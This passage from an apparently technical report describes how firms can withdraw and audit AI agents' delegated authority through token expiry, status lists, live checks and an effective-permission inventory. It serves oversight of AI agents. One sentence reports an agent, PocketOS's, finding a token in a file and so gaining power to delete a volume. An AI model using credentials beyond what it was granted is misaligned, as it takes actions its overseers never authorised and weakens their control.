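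Work the agent has already queued needs separate treatment. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing an approval may invalidate a queued message. Suppose an agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, and the manager withdraws its authority on Wednesday. Every gateway may refuse the agent's new calls while the bank still pays on Friday. The tests don't cover this, because they counted only calls made after the revocation. To prevent this, the bank would have to check the authority again before paying, or the firm would have to cancel everything the agent had queued. A reservation ledger makes those payments easier to find, because it lists the money reserved for them.

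### Expiry, lists and online checks

A firm can also issue short-lived tokens, publish a list of withdrawn tokens, or have each service check with a central server before every action, rather than rely on messages to every gateway.

| Method | Longest delay for new actions | If the central service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The token's life, plus the time the issuer takes to learn of the withdrawal | Agents work until their tokens expire |
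| Status list | The time services may keep a copy, plus the time needed to publish a new list | Services work until their copy is too old |
| Online check | The time the server takes to record the withdrawal | No action can pass the check |

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure as *v*(*t* + *δ*), where *v* is the rate of calls, *t* the token's life and *δ* the delay before news of the withdrawal arrives. An agent that makes 10 calls a minute with a 15-minute token and a two-minute delay could make 170 calls after the withdrawal. One-minute tokens would cut this to 30. But 155 agents would then need 155 new tokens every minute, and a failure at the issuer would stop them all within a minute.

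A status list is a signed record of which tokens are still valid, and services can cache it as they do a list of public keys. If they keep copies for five minutes and publishing an update takes two, the same agent could make 70 more calls. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), which defines a format for these lists, was awaiting publication as a proposed internet standard in November 2026. An IETF reviewer questioned how strict some of its requirements were. For example, a list can set a maximum storage time, but a service only "should" fetch a fresh copy afterwards. A company that relies on the list for payments should make fetching a fresh copy mandatory.

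The Authority Protocol, which combines stored and live checks, accepts a stored status only while it is newer than the shorter of two age limits, one set by the level of risk and the other by the firm's policy. For payments subject to a shared limit, a live check adds little dependence on a central service, because each payment already requires contacting the ledger. Stored lists suit low-risk reading, where a few minutes' delay matters less than keeping the agents working.

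### An inventory of effective authority

A list of grants would show Rahman's permission and marketing's on separate lines, perhaps hundreds of lines apart. To show the combination, a periodic inventory has to calculate what each agent can do through all the paths that lead to it.

Let *P*(*u*, *v*) be the permissions that *u* grants to *v*. The effective permissions of agent *v* are

*E*(*v*) = the union, over every *u* that delegates to *v*, of *E*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*u*, *v*).

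The calculation starts with the people in the firm's authority record and works outwards. Each link can only narrow the permissions that pass through it, but permissions from different links add up. The inventory then removes anything a hard boundary forbids.

If no delegation leads back to an earlier agent, the software can visit each link once instead of tracing every path separately. For example, if there are ten layers of two agents, and the firm and every agent delegate to both agents in the next layer, there are 38 links but 1,024 paths from the firm to the last layer. VERA's similar calculation took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, although checking the signatures in its proofs took nearly half a second.

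For the reporting agent, the result might look like this:

| Permission | Source | Withdrawals needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ledgers | Finance agent and audit agent | Both |
| Email customers | Marketing agent | One |
| Buy market data | Finance agent, up to $300 a purchase; marketing agent, up to $500 | Both |

The inventory should flag the first two rows as a forbidden combination. Rahman can also see from the first row that withdrawing her own grant won't stop the agent from reading the ledgers.

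Amounts need more care than permissions. Each path's limit on a single purchase is the lowest limit along that path. The agent can use whichever path has the highest limit, so here it can spend $500 at once. It can spend $1,000 a month if both paths draw on the same $1,000 budget, or $2,000 if each draws on its own $1,000 budget. The inventory should calculate these limits for groups of agents too, or it will miss the two helpers with $600 each.

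An agent's access can also change without a new grant, as it does under Ibrahim and Li's rule about active sessions. An inventory taken on Sunday night might show no access to files that the agent will open on Monday morning. The inventory should therefore list both what the agent can do now and what it could do once the remaining conditions are met. It should also include tokens that still work after a withdrawal, pending payments, and gateways that have not confirmed a revocation.

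Some authority won't appear in any delegation graph. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file, so even a complete map of the grants made to it would not have shown that it could delete a volume. The firm has to list the tokens each service accepts, find where they are stored, and count each one as authority held by every agent that can read it.

Agents that run for a few seconds may start and finish between two inventories, so the firm should also run the calculation whenever somebody proposes a new grant. Rahman would then learn, before she signs, that the reporting agent can already email customers.
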